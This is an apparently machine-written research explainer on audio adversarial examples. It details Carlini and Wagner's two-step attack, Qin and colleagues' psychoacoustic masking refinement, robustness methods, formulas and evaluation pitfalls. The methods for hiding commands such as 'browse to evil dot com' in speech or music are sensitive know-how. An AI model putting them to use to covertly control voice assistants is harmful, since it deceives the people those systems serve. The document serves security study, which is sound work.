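# Two-step generation and refinement of audio adversarial examples

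## What must an audio adversarial example achieve?

An audio adversarial example is a recording altered so that a speech recogniser, which turns sound into text, outputs words that a human listener does not hear. The alteration is usually a quiet added sound, computed for one recording and one recogniser. Security researchers study these recordings because voice assistants and transcription services act on the recogniser's text, regardless of what people hear.

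In a well-known early case, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's open implementation of the DeepSpeech recogniser in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. Their demonstration page, which has the same title, includes two clips in which a listener hears "without the dataset the article is useless". DeepSpeech transcribes one correctly but transcribes the other as "okay google browse to evil dot com". A close listener can hear a slight difference between the clips. The original audio need not contain speech. DeepSpeech normally outputs nothing for a four-second extract from a Bach cello suite on the same page, but it transcribes the altered version as "speech can be embedded in music".

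### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second for microphone speech, each giving the air pressure at one instant. Most recognisers first cut this list into short overlapping windows. The textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* describes a typical set-up in which each window lasts 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10. A Fourier transform computes how much energy the window contains at each frequency. A bank of filters then pools those energies into 80 or 128 bands, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, to roughly imitate human hearing, and the system takes the logarithm of each band's energy. The resulting short list of spectral features is called a frame. Some recognisers, such as the open model wav2vec 2.0, skip this hand-designed stage and learn their features from the raw waveform.

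A neural network turns the frames into probabilities for letters or other symbols. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe two common designs. DeepSpeech uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in which the network outputs one set of probabilities per frame, covering every letter and a special blank. The system picks a symbol for each frame, merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. A blank between the two n's in "dinner" prevents the system from merging them. In an encoder-decoder, such as OpenAI's Whisper, the network produces the text one symbol at a time, and the probabilities for each symbol depend on the audio and on the symbols already produced. Both designs end with decoding, which chooses one text based on these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol at each step, while beam search carries several candidate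 texts forward and keeps the best.

New speech recognisers still use CTC. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) presents one with 470 million parameters. IBM's engineers chose CTC because adding a large language model makes transcription slower and more costly.

Engineers train such a network by gradient descent. They define a loss, a number that is low when the network gives high probability to the correct transcript. They then compute how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, change all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeat. An attacker can use the same procedure to change the recording instead. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed, replaces the correct transcript with the target phrase, and computes the gradient back through the network and the spectral features to each sample of the waveform. Each step changes the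 samples slightly, and after enough steps the recogniser outputs the target phrase.

This only works directly for someone who has the network's parameters and can compute gradients through it, which is called the white-box setting. This assumption is more realistic than it may sound, since 74 of the 86 models listed on 27 March 2026 in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public ranking of speech recognisers, were open-source. Some attacks only query the recogniser, but research on two-step methods has mostly assumed white-box access.

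### Three requirements and a formula

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, ask three things of an adversarial recording.

An audio adversarial example must make the speech recognizer output the exact target phrase. Spoiling a transcript, such as turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" in Carlini and Wagner's example, is easier and much less useful to an attacker. They count a success only when the output has no misspellings or extra characters. The target may be unrelated to the original. Qin and colleagues paired a LibriSpeech recording that begins "the more she is engaged in her proper duties" with a target that begins "old will is a fine fellow but poor and helpless". They kept the two phrases to about the same length because they considered it unrealistic to force twenty words out of a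 ten-word clip.

The change to the audio must also be hard to hear. By a strict standard, a listener cannot tell the altered recording from the original. Some researchers accept a weaker standard, where listeners may notice noise but hear no words in it and have no reason to be suspicious.

Finally, it must be robust, meaning that the target phrase is still recognized after the audio passes through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, or in other studies after noise, compression or filtering. This requirement conflicts with the previous one because a louder perturbation survives more distortion but is easier to notice. Recent work on open models has not resolved this conflict. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, played adversarial recordings through a portable speaker into a laptop's microphone. The best version produced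 the exact target in 40% of playbacks, and people still heard the perturbation as noise.

Most attacks solve some variant of one optimisation problem. Write x for the original recording, δ for the perturbation (the sound added to it) and f for the recogniser. The attacker then looks for the δ that will

minimise loss(f(x + δ), target) + α · size(δ), subject to size(δ) < ε.

The loss term is low when the recogniser is close to outputting the target phrase. The size term penalises large perturbations, and the weight α sets how strongly. The bound ε is a hard limit on the perturbation's size, and some attacks set α to zero and rely on this bound alone. Size is often measured as the largest change to any single audio sample, which is easy to compute but only loosely related to what people hear.

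Researchers have improved on this basic form with three ideas, each changing a different part of it. One of them, auditory masking, changes how the size of δ is measured. A loud sound hides quieter sounds close to it in frequency, so at any moment of a recording, each frequency has a masking threshold, the level below which an added sound can't be heard. Audio compression uses the same effect to discard sounds that listeners wouldn't notice were missing. An attacker who penalises only the part of δ above the threshold can add a good deal of energy where the speech masks it.

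A room impulse response is what a microphone would pick up if the loudspeaker emitted one sharp click, including the click's echoes from walls and furniture. Convolving a recording with this response adds a delayed, weakened copy of the recording for each echo, which imitates playback in that room. The attacker uses the convolved recording as the input to f, and so optimises for the sound that would reach the microphone.

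But an attacker rarely knows the room in advance, and a perturbation fitted to one set of echoes may fail with another. Expectation over transformation, a method first used on images, addresses this by applying a random distortion, such as the echoes of a new room, at each step of the optimisation and computing the loss on the distorted recording. Over many steps this lowers the average loss across the rooms that might come up, though the attacker still has to guess the range of rooms correctly.

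### Measuring success

Success rate is the share of trials in which the output matches the target phrase exactly. This is a strict standard even for ordinary transcription. Lingvo, the recogniser that Qin and colleagues attacked, had a word error rate of 4.47% on 1,000 clean recordings, yet it got only 58.6% of the sentences entirely right. Papers also differ in what they count as a trial. Protopopov counts playbacks, while *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) counts recordings and treats one as a success if the target phrase appeared at least once during the optimisation. This measure does not show whether the phrase would appear again after playback.

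Word error rate measures partial success. It is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the number of words in the reference text. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion against a thirteen-word reference, a rate of 76.9%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. In a targeted attack the reference is the target phrase, so the attacker wants a low rate. If the target is "please open the door" and the recogniser outputs "please open a door", the word error rate is 25%, but the attempt still counts as a failure in the success rate.

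For attacks that only aim to ruin the transcript, a higher word error rate, not a lower one, means a more successful attack, because the reference is what the speaker really said. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a rate of 78.23% for such attacks after smartphones re-recorded the sound from a loudspeaker. For targeted attacks, a rate just under 100% does not show partial success. Ettenhofer and colleagues found such rates for attacks that had not changed the transcript at all, because the original sentences shared a few words with the target.

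### Measuring what people hear

The commonest figure for audibility is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the original recording relative to the perturbation. In decibels it is 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the summed squares of the samples. At 27 dB the perturbation has about one five-hundredth of the recording's power. (Carlini and Wagner compare the loudest samples instead of the total power, so their decibel figures are not interchangeable with these.)

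The ratio does not account for masking, so it can be seriously misleading. Ettenhofer and colleagues compared a plain attack with one that used a masking penalty. The plain attack averaged 22.7 dB and the masking attack 7.1 dB, so the masked perturbations had about 37 times as much power. Yet listeners judged 36% of the masked clips to be clean, against 14% of the others. The paper's own table shows that the signal-to-noise ratio fell, although its abstract describes the ratio as improved.

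Automatic quality scores are designed to do better by comparing the altered recording with the original through a model of hearing or a trained network. Two common scores are STOI, which estimates how intelligible the speech remains on a scale from 0 to 1, and PESQ, which estimates overall quality on a scale that goes up to about 4.5. For roughly four hours of adversarial Polish speech at 27 dB, *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports a STOI of 0.97 and a PESQ of 3.0, and notes that the perturbation may be faintly audible as a hiss in the pauses between words. A near-perfect STOI therefore shows that the original words are still clear, but not that the perturbation is inaudible.

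Listening studies have cast some doubt on how well these formulas match human perception. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), on attacks against speaker-identification systems, argues that signal-to-noise ratio and sample-wise norms do not directly reflect perception, and uses a listening study to choose among the formulas. A much larger study, *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025), had 200 volunteers judge 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips and concluded that the field needed a measure closer to human judgement. Those clips were music, so the result should be applied to speech with some caution.

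That leaves listening tests, which are slow and small but measure what people hear. Qin and colleagues used three designs. Listeners heard one clip and said whether it contained any noise, heard two and picked the more natural one, or heard two and said whether they were identical. The answers are hard to interpret without a baseline. In the main study, listeners reported noise in 19% of the untouched recordings and called two copies of the same file identical only 85% of the time. The baseline also depends on the other clips in the test. When the researchers repeated the test with much noisier adversarial clips included, reports of noise in clean audio dropped to 6%, presumably because the clean clips sounded cleaner by comparison.

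Other listening tests measure different things. In *Dompteur* (2021), a paper on a defence, listeners rated adversarial clips against an unmodified reference, with a deliberately noisier clip included to mark the low end of the scale. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) asked 25 people per recording whether they heard anything abnormal, then whether they heard any words, and then which of eight phrases was hidden in it. Listeners can notice an abnormal sound but fail to identify the phrase, so the meaning of a claim that they "did not notice" depends on the question they answered.

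### Files, simulated rooms and loudspeakers

All of these figures also depend on how the sound reached the recogniser. In the easiest case, the attacker submits the audio file directly and every sample arrives intact. Playing the audio aloud degrades a fine perturbation, and *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) lists the equipment's frequency response, static and background noise among the causes. *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, adds distance and treats telephone networks as a separate channel.

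Simulated rooms lie in between. Software computes impulse responses from a room's dimensions, its reverberation and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, so a researcher can test a recording in many rooms without physically playing it. But the simulation includes only the distortions that its designers modeled.

The gaps between these conditions are large. The hidden recordings that Qin and colleagues made without accounting for room acoustics succeeded 100% of the time as files and 0% in simulated rooms. Ettenhofer and colleagues trained against simulated rooms, where two versions of their attack reached average word error rates of 37% and 26%. Both versions had error rates above 94% when played in a small office with the microphone half a metre away. Ettenhofer and colleagues suspected that their simulation had left out the sound characteristics of the loudspeaker and microphone.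 A result from a simulated room is therefore weak evidence about a real one, so this report uses "over the air" only for sound played through a real loudspeaker and recorded with a real microphone.

### Two steps, and two kinds of separation

Because the three requirements conflict, most researchers have not tried to meet them all at once. They usually start by finding a perturbation that produces the target phrase, with only a crude limit on its size. They then refine that perturbation to make it harder to hear, more robust, or both. To hide a perturbation, for example, Qin and colleagues first set α to zero and keep every sample of δ within a shrinking bound. Then they lift the bound and add a masking penalty. The loss for the target phrase stays in place throughout, since refinement could otherwise erase the attack.

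Such a pipeline may separate the goals by schedule, so that the optimiser works on one before the other, or by objective, so that different stages minimise different losses. The hiding procedure just described does both, but a method can do one without the other. For robustness, Qin and colleagues again run two phases, but both minimise the same average loss over simulated rooms. The phases differ in the learning rate, the bound, and the test for success, which uses one random room in the first phase and a set of ten in the second. Protopopov's attack has a single loop and a single formula, but the weight on masking starts at zero and rises only when the recogniser outputs the target phrase in every simulated room, so the early iterations ignore audibility just as a separate first step would. A method could also separate the goals by objective but not by schedule, alternating within one loop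 between updates that promote the target phrase and updates that reduce audibility.

Ettenhofer and colleagues include both audibility and robustness in the loss from the first iteration, which makes their method fully integrated optimisation. A two-step method may differ from one like this in its schedule, its objective or both, so a difference in results is hard to attribute unless the experimenters varied one at a time.

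## What does the first step produce, and why was a second one added?

Much of the later work on hiding perturbations and making them more robust, including Qin and colleagues' two-phase method, starts from the attack in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. In its basic form, that attack has one step, a search for a quiet perturbation that makes DeepSpeech output the target phrase. To measure how far DeepSpeech still is from that phrase, Carlini and Wagner used the CTC loss, the same measure engineers use to train DeepSpeech.

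### A loss for a whole phrase

DeepSpeech uses 50 frames per second of audio. The attacker chooses a target phrase but not a symbol for each frame. Because CTC merges repeats and then deletes blanks, many frame-by-frame sequences, called alignments, yield the same phrase. If "–" stands for the blank, the six-frame sequences "a a b – – b" and "a b b – b b" both become "abb".

The probability of an alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities, frame by frame. The probability of the phrase is the sum over all its alignments, and the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

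CTC loss = −log Σ_π Π_i y_i(π_i),

where π runs over the alignments of the target phrase and y_i(π_i) is the probability, in frame i, of the symbol that π puts there.

For example, suppose that in each of two frames the blank (–) has probability 0.6 and "a" has 0.4. Three alignments give the text "a": "a a" (0.16), "a –" (0.24) and "– a" (0.24). Their probabilities add up to 0.64, so the CTC loss for "a" is about 0.45. Only "– –" gives an empty text, with probability 0.36. Yet a greedy decoder picks the blank in each frame and outputs nothing, while a beam search that adds up the alignments outputs "a". *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) describes a similar disagreement between the two decoders, and also shows that 100 frames and a 50-letter text allow almost 10⁴⁰ alignments. Dynamic programming keeps the sum manageable by merging alignments that have reached the same point in the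 text at the same frame. The result is differentiable, as gradient descent requires.

### Keeping the perturbation small

Carlini and Wagner measure a perturbation's loudness in decibels by comparing its loudest sample with the recording's. The figure is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the recording, and lower is better. Minimising this peak level directly, together with the CTC loss, does not work well. The two researchers had met the same problem with image classifiers in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016).

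Penalising the peak of δ works poorly because the peak depends on only one sample at a time. Suppose two samples are 0.50 and 0.49. The penalty acts only on the larger, so a gradient step lowers that one, but the target-phrase loss can raise the other. If the values become 0.49 and 0.50, the next step undoes the change. The optimiser then oscillates and makes almost no progress.

So they moved the peak level out of the formula and into a limit, τ. The attack minimises

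‖δ‖² + c · CTC loss(x + δ, target), subject to peak level of δ ≤ τ.

The squared term prevents the oscillation by penalising every sample at once, and c sets the weight of the target phrase. At first τ is loose. Each time the optimiser finds a perturbation that works, the attack lowers τ and continues from that perturbation, until it finds no further solution. The first step therefore already refines the perturbation repeatedly, but only by tightening a crude cap on the loudest sample. Zong, Chow and colleagues (2022) object in *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that such a cap applies equally everywhere and leaves noise clearly audible in quiet passages.

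Carlini and Wagner tried the attack on 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten random target phrases for each. It succeeded every time, with a mean distortion of −31 dB. At that level, the perturbation's loudest sample is about one thirty-fifth of the recording's. The 95% interval ran from −15 dB, or more than a sixth of the recording's peak, to −45 dB. Generating one example took about an hour on a single graphics card. Carlini and Wagner compare 31 dB to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. That does not mean the perturbation is inaudible, and they report no listening test. Later researchers ran listening tests with this attack as the baseline.

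The amount of distortion the attack needs depends on the source audio and the target output. Each extra letter in the target added about 0.1 dB. Making DeepSpeech output nothing took less than −45 dB, whereas turning classical music into a chosen phrase took −20 dB on average and 20,000 iterations instead of at most 5,000. Carlini and Wagner think the ease of silencing speech partly explains why longer recordings seemed easier to attack, though they could not establish this tendency statistically. A long recording already contains many useful sounds, and the attacker can silence the rest.

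The long search seems necessary. On images, a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign is often enough. When Carlini and Wagner tried this on audio, the loss fell quickly at first, then levelled off well short of producing the target phrase. They attribute this to the non-linearity of the spectral features and of DeepSpeech's many recurrent steps.

The 100% success rate was measured on one recogniser in one set-up. Fang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, used the attack as a baseline on the newer Conformer-CTC model, where it succeeded in 44% of trials at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.8 dB. The drop can't be attributed to the newer model alone, because they were studying two people talking at once and had the baseline turn one short synthetic command into another.

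### The two-step attack

Minimising the CTC loss uses some of the perturbation on letters that are already right. The loss reaches zero only when the target phrase has probability 1, but the recogniser outputs the phrase long before that. In one example that Carlini and Wagner plot, the transcript became correct once the loss fell below 10, which is a probability of roughly one in 22,000. The most likely phrase can still be very improbable because there are so many possible phrases. After that point, gradient descent keeps raising the probability of a phrase the recogniser already outputs. If DeepSpeech outputs "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", only the last letter needs to change, but the CTC loss also falls when the A becomes more A-like.

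They therefore designed a margin loss. For one frame it is

max( highest score of any other symbol − score of the wanted symbol, 0 ).

If D scores 3 and X scores 5, the loss is 2. Once D overtakes X, the loss is zero and so is its gradient, and the frame stops adding to the perturbation. (The formula as printed in *Audio Adversarial Examples* has the two scores the wrong way round; *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* has them in this order.)

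This loss needs to know which symbol the attacker wants in each frame, and the target phrase alone does not settle that. Trying every alignment would take far too long. What Carlini and Wagner call their "two-step attack" gets the alignment from a solution that already works:

1. Run the attack with the CTC loss until it succeeds, and note the most probable symbol in each frame. These symbols form an alignment of the target phrase.
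2. Fix that alignment and start again from the perturbation just found, now minimising ‖δ‖² plus the margin losses of all the frames, still under the limit τ. Each frame has its own weight, because some letters are harder to produce than others, and a single weight would have to be large enough for the hardest.

Carlini and Wagner use the margin loss in a separate second step because it cannot be written down until the first step has succeeded. In another experiment, their target had one letter for every frame, the maximum of 50 letters per second. Only one alignment exists for such a target, so they could apply the margin loss directly, with no first step. The difficulty remained in 2026, when *TransferBreaker* adapted Carlini and Wagner's image attack to current recognisers. It used the ordinary training loss instead, because the margin loss is undefined for text of variable length.

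Refinement lowered the mean distortion from −31 dB to −38 dB, which cuts the peak of the perturbation by more than half. The margin loss may not account for all of this improvement, because the refinement stage also adds separate weights and further optimisation, and the paper gives no figures for these on their own.

The quieter examples come with a weaker guarantee, because they are certain to work only against a greedy decoder. With beam search, the output was often closer to the target than to the original words, but not an exact match. The two-frame case shows how this can happen. Suppose the attacker wanted silence. The blank leads in both frames, so the margin loss is zero and cannot be improved. A greedy decoder then outputs nothing, but beam search still outputs "a". This is a serious restriction, since *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (Park, Ji and Kim,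 2021) describes DeepSpeech's standard decoding as a beam search followed by a language model that favours plausible word sequences. Popular accounts missed this restriction. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* describes the second step as shrinking the distortion until nobody can hear it, with success "100% of the time".

So an early refinement stage already made examples quieter but less robust, if robustness includes working with a different decoder. In *Towards Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) attribute this loss of robustness to the fixed alignment. They also object that a refinement that needs a working example cannot speed up the search for one. In their measurements, correcting the last three wrong letters took 55% of the generation time. While running, their own attack locates the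 parts of the audio that produce the wrong letters and gives the perturbation more weight there. It took about four minutes per example, with a mean distortion of −47 dB. Their comparison table slightly favors Carlini and Wagner, whose row combines the hour reported for the CTC attack alone with the −38 dB of the refined attack. Liu and colleagues' method still has stages, since it switches to smaller steps once the target phrase appears.

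### The price of robustness

Carlini and Wagner's ordinary examples lost the target phrase when they added random noise to each sample, even noise too weak to change the transcription of normal speech. They also made examples that survived noise at −30 dB, by aiming for a high-confidence solution and optimising over random noise with expectation over transformation. This increased the distortion by about 10 dB, which roughly triples its amplitude.

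Making the adversarial examples survive MP3 compression made the perturbation about 15 dB louder, which is between five and six times the amplitude. MP3 encoding has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner compressed the audio before it entered the recogniser and, when computing the gradient, treated the compression as if it had changed nothing. Individual steps are probably wrong under this assumption, but on average they point in a useful direction. Starting from a mean of −31 dB, the 15 dB increase would give about −16 dB, and the 10 dB increase in their other version would give about −21 dB. They report no success rates for either version.

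None of their examples worked over the air. Some stopped working when saved, because the samples were rounded to 16-bit integers. In the slides for a 2018 talk on *Audio Adversarial Examples*, they mention having to add noise during the optimisation to prevent this. In an independent test reported in *ADAGIO*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) made 500 examples with the unmodified attack. Of these, 92% worked as uncompressed files, but none worked after compression with MP3 or AMR, a codec designed for speech.

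### Just past the boundary

All possible recordings can be treated as points in a space, with a decision boundary wherever DeepSpeech's output changes from one text to another. The adversarial example must lie across such a boundary from the original recording. The target-phrase loss pushes it away from the original until it crosses. The penalty on size then pulls it back towards the original, and each cut in τ leaves less room beyond the boundary. The smallest perturbation that works therefore puts the recording just past the boundary, where a small disturbance in the wrong direction is enough to move it back across.

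The margin loss stops changing the example once it reaches the decision boundary. For images, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* includes a setting, κ, that makes the optimiser continue until the target label's score leads by κ. The CTC loss has no such stopping point, which probably explains why the louder examples from the first step also work with beam search.

Requiring an exact match makes the examples more fragile, because one wrong letter counts as a failure. A two-second clip has 100 frames. If a disturbance had an independent 1% chance of changing the output at each frame, all 100 would stay the same only 37% of the time.

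Park and colleagues measured the effect on DeepSpeech. In 50 ordinary recordings, the gap between the best-scoring letter and the runner-up varied widely and was often large. In 50 adversarial recordings it was smaller, clustering around 4 to 6. They suspect that the top score belongs to the target phrase and the runners-up to the words spoken in the original recording, which the perturbation has to leave audible. When they added random noise to the scores, the estimated chance of another letter taking the lead was at least 0.4 for adversarial audio. For ordinary speech it was 0.02 to 0.24, depending on whether the speech had been played aloud. A gap of 4 is still a clear lead, so the adversarial examples were nearer the boundary than ordinary speech but not on it.

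Zong and colleagues changed individual recordings step by step, along the gradient and along a random direction perpendicular to it, and observed how the transcripts changed. Slight changes sharply altered the transcripts of targeted adversarial examples but had much less effect on those of correctly transcribed speech. The pattern was the same on two recognisers, DeepSpeech and DeepSpeech2, and for perturbations limited by a masking threshold instead of a peak level, so this sensitivity does not come from Carlini and Wagner's particular measure of perturbation size.

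Distance to the boundary is only one reason these recordings are fragile. The optimiser also fits the perturbation to one exact division of the audio into frames. In *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020) added less than 0.05 seconds of silence to the start of four otherwise unchanged adversarial recordings, which shifted the point at which DeepSpeech cuts the audio into frames. The attack generally failed, with transcripts up to 30 letter edits away from the target. A shift of 320 samples, one whole frame, restores the original division, but an attacker couldn't control the shift this precisely in a room, where moving the microphone by 2.1 centimetres delays the sound by one sample. To prevent these failures, Dörr and colleagues randomly varied the amount of silence during the optimisation, so that the perturbation could not depend on any single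 division into frames.

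## How does refinement hide the perturbation?

The first step caps the perturbation's loudest sample, but this leaves noise audible in the pauses between words. The refinement stage that Qin and colleagues published in 2019 confines the perturbation to times and frequencies where the speech masks it, even if this makes it louder overall. This works because a recogniser has no equivalent of masking. Its filter bank measures the energy at 1,200 Hz whether or not a person could hear it next to a louder sound at 1,000 Hz.

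Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues had already hidden perturbations this way in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018). They attacked Kaldi, an open toolkit that combines a neural network with an older statistical model of speech, and limited the perturbation with the hearing thresholds that MP3 compression uses. Up to 98% of their attacks succeeded, a ten-second file took less than two minutes, and listeners who transcribed the results wrote down only the original words. Schönherr and colleagues applied the thresholds while searching for a perturbation that produced the target phrase, whereas Qin and colleagues first find a perturbation that works and then hide it. Qin and colleagues did not compare the two sets of results because the recognisers are too different.

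Their own target, Lingvo, is an encoder-decoder. Its loss is the cross-entropy, the sum of the negative log probabilities of the target phrase's symbols, each given the audio and the symbols before it. Carlini and Wagner used their second step to find and fix an alignment, but an encoder-decoder does not assign a symbol to every frame, so the second step here serves only to make the perturbation harder to hear.

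### What a loud sound hides

Even in silence, people miss sounds below a certain level, called the threshold in quiet. The handbook chapter *Psychoacoustics* explains that this threshold is defined statistically, for example as the level at which a listener detects a tone 75% of the time. Published curves show the average for many young listeners with normal hearing. One person's threshold at a given frequency can differ from the average by as much as 20 dB and still count as normal, so a perturbation just below the average threshold may be audible to someone with sharp hearing.

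A louder sound, the masker, raises the hearing threshold at frequencies near its own. Experimenters measure this by holding the masker constant and finding the faintest audible tone at each surrounding frequency. The resulting curve peaks at the masker's frequency, dropping steeply towards lower frequencies and more gently towards higher ones. The upper slope flattens as the masker gets louder. A loud sound therefore hides more above its own frequency than below it, which is called the upward spread of masking.

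### Building the masking threshold

Qin and colleagues turn these facts into a number for every frequency at every moment of the recording. The procedure has four parts.

**Spectrum.** They cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, with a new window every 512. At 16,000 samples per second, a window lasts 128 milliseconds and a new one starts every 32. A Fourier transform of each window gives values s_x(k) at 1,025 frequencies about 8 Hz apart, and the level at each, in decibels, is

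p_x(k) = 10 log₁₀ |s_x(k) / N|², where N = 2,048.

The threshold in quiet is an absolute sound level, but nothing in an audio file determines how loudly someone will play it. The attack has to assume a volume, and it shifts all the levels so that the strongest component is at 96 dB:

p̄_x(k) = 96 − max p_x + p_x(k).

Refinement shifts the levels of the perturbation by the same amount as those of the speech, p̄_δ(k) = 96 − max p_x + p_δ(k), so the difference between them stays the same.

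**Choice of maskers.** A frequency counts as a masker if it meets three conditions. Its level must be at least as high as that of the frequencies on either side. It must lie above the threshold in quiet, for which Qin and colleagues use the standard approximation

ATH(F) = 3.64 F^(−0.8) − 6.5 e^(−0.6 (F − 3.3)²) + 0.001 F⁴,

with F in kilohertz. This gives 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3.4 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, close to where the outer ear amplifies sound most. Finally, the masker must be the strongest component within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the range of hearing into 24 bands, each one Bark wide, that reflect how finely the ear separates frequencies. A band covers about 160 Hz near 1,000 Hz but about 1,300 Hz near 7,000 Hz. The formula for converting a frequency f in hertz is

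b(f) = 13 arctan(0.00076 f) + 3.5 arctan((f / 7500)²).

The power of the two neighbouring frequencies is then added to the masker's own.

Speech contains both tonal sounds and noisy ones, such as "s". Taghipour, Jaikumar and Edler note that noise masks more strongly than a tone. Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a tone, which is the cautious choice because it lowers the threshold and forces the perturbation to be quieter.

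**Spreading.** Each masker i raises the threshold at each nearby frequency j. If Δb is the distance from i to j in Bark, the masker alone would put the threshold at

T(i, j) = p̄_x(i) − 6.025 − 0.275 b(i) + S,

where

- S = 27 Δb if j is at or below the masker's frequency, so that Δb is zero or negative;
- S = (−27 + 0.37 max(p̄_x(i) − 40, 0)) Δb if j is above it.

The curve is a triangle. Its lower slope always falls by 27 dB per Bark. Its upper slope is just as steep for maskers up to 40 dB and flatter for louder ones, an effect called the upward spread of masking. Seeber (2006), in *Spreading in bark scale*, a message to a mailing list on hearing, traces the triangle to a model Maiwald published in 1967 and describes it as a first approximation.

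**Summation.** The masking threshold θ_x combines the contributions of all the maskers with the threshold in quiet:

θ_x(j) = 10 log₁₀ ( 10^(ATH(j)/10) + Σ_i 10^(T(i, j)/10) ).

(Qin and colleagues describe masking as additive "in the logarithmic domain", but this formula converts decibels to power before adding.)

Audio compression uses the same procedure. *Example Codec Perceptual Model*, a textbook section on the MPEG-1 standard, describes computing a spectrum, finding a threshold for each masker, and summing the thresholds' powers. A compressor uses the result to calculate how much rounding error it can introduce without anyone hearing it, and the attacker uses that same allowance for the perturbation.

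### One masker in numbers

Suppose the speech has a 70 dB masker at 1,000 Hz, and the attacker wants to add sound at 1,200 Hz. On the Bark scale these frequencies are 8.51 and 9.70, so Δb is 1.19. The fixed part of the formula subtracts 6.025 + 0.275 × 8.51, or 8.4 dB. The upper slope is −27 + 0.37 × 30 = −15.9 dB per Bark, which subtracts another 18.9 dB over 1.19 Bark. The masking threshold at 1,200 Hz is therefore 70 − 8.4 − 18.9 = 42.7 dB.

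The threshold in quiet at 1,200 Hz is 2.7 dB, too low to affect the sum. The masker raises the threshold by 40 dB, so the perturbation can have 100 times the amplitude that a listener would just notice in silence. It still has to stay 27 dB below the masker, at about one twenty-third of the masker's amplitude.

| Frequency | Threshold in quiet | With a 70 dB masker at 1,000 Hz | With an 80 dB masker at 1,000 Hz |
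|---|---|---|---|
| 800 Hz | 4.2 dB | 24.7 dB | 34.7 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 3.4 dB | 61.6 dB | 71.6 dB |
| 1,200 Hz | 2.7 dB | 42.7 dB | 57.1 dB |

The attacker can add much more sound 200 Hz above the masker than 200 Hz below it. Making the masker 10 dB louder raises the threshold by 10 dB at 800 Hz but 14.4 dB at 1,200 Hz. Real speech has many maskers in each window, and a second one with the same effect at 1,200 Hz would raise the threshold there by another 3 dB.

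The upper slope depends on the masker's absolute level, so the assumed playback volume matters. If the masker is the strongest component in the recording, the attack assigns it a level of 96 dB, and the formula puts the threshold at 1,200 Hz about 16 dB below it. If someone plays the clip 30 dB more quietly, the masker is at 66 dB and the threshold is about 29 dB below it. A perturbation that was just hidden at the assumed volume would then be 13 dB above the threshold. But in the pauses, quieter playback helps the attacker, because the perturbation drops further below the threshold in quiet.

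### The masking loss

The masking loss is the average amount by which the perturbation exceeds the threshold. For one window it is

ℓ_θ(x, δ) = (1 / 1025) Σ_k max( p̄_δ(k) − θ_x(k), 0 ).

With the 70 dB masker, a perturbation of 50 dB at 1,200 Hz exceeds the threshold by 7.3 dB and adds 7.3 to the sum. A perturbation of 40 dB or 10 dB adds nothing. Like Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, the masking loss has no gradient once its condition holds, so making a hidden component quieter does not reduce it further. The threshold depends only on the original recording, so the attacker computes it once, before optimisation starts.

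Because of the averaging, a single component 40 dB above the threshold raises the loss as much as 40 components that are each 1 dB above it, although a listener would probably notice the single component more easily. The loss measures how far the perturbation is from satisfying the hearing model, which is only a rough guide to how noticeable the perturbation is.

Decibels can also make the optimisation unstable, because the slope of a logarithm grows without limit as the power approaches zero. To avoid this, Qin and colleagues give a second version of the loss that compares powers directly, without logarithms. It penalises large excesses far more heavily. In the example, raising the perturbation at 1,200 Hz from 50 to 60 dB multiplies the penalty by 2.4 in the decibel version and by 12 in the power version.

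Researchers still use masking losses, as Protopopov did in 2026, and some use them for defense as well as attack. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) adds noise to a person's voice recordings to protect them from speech-synthesis systems, and hides the noise with a loss that averages the excess over the threshold in the same way.

### The two stages

The full objective combines Lingvo's loss for the target phrase y with the masking loss:

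ℓ(x, δ, y) = ℓ_net(f(x + δ), y) + α · ℓ_θ(x, δ).

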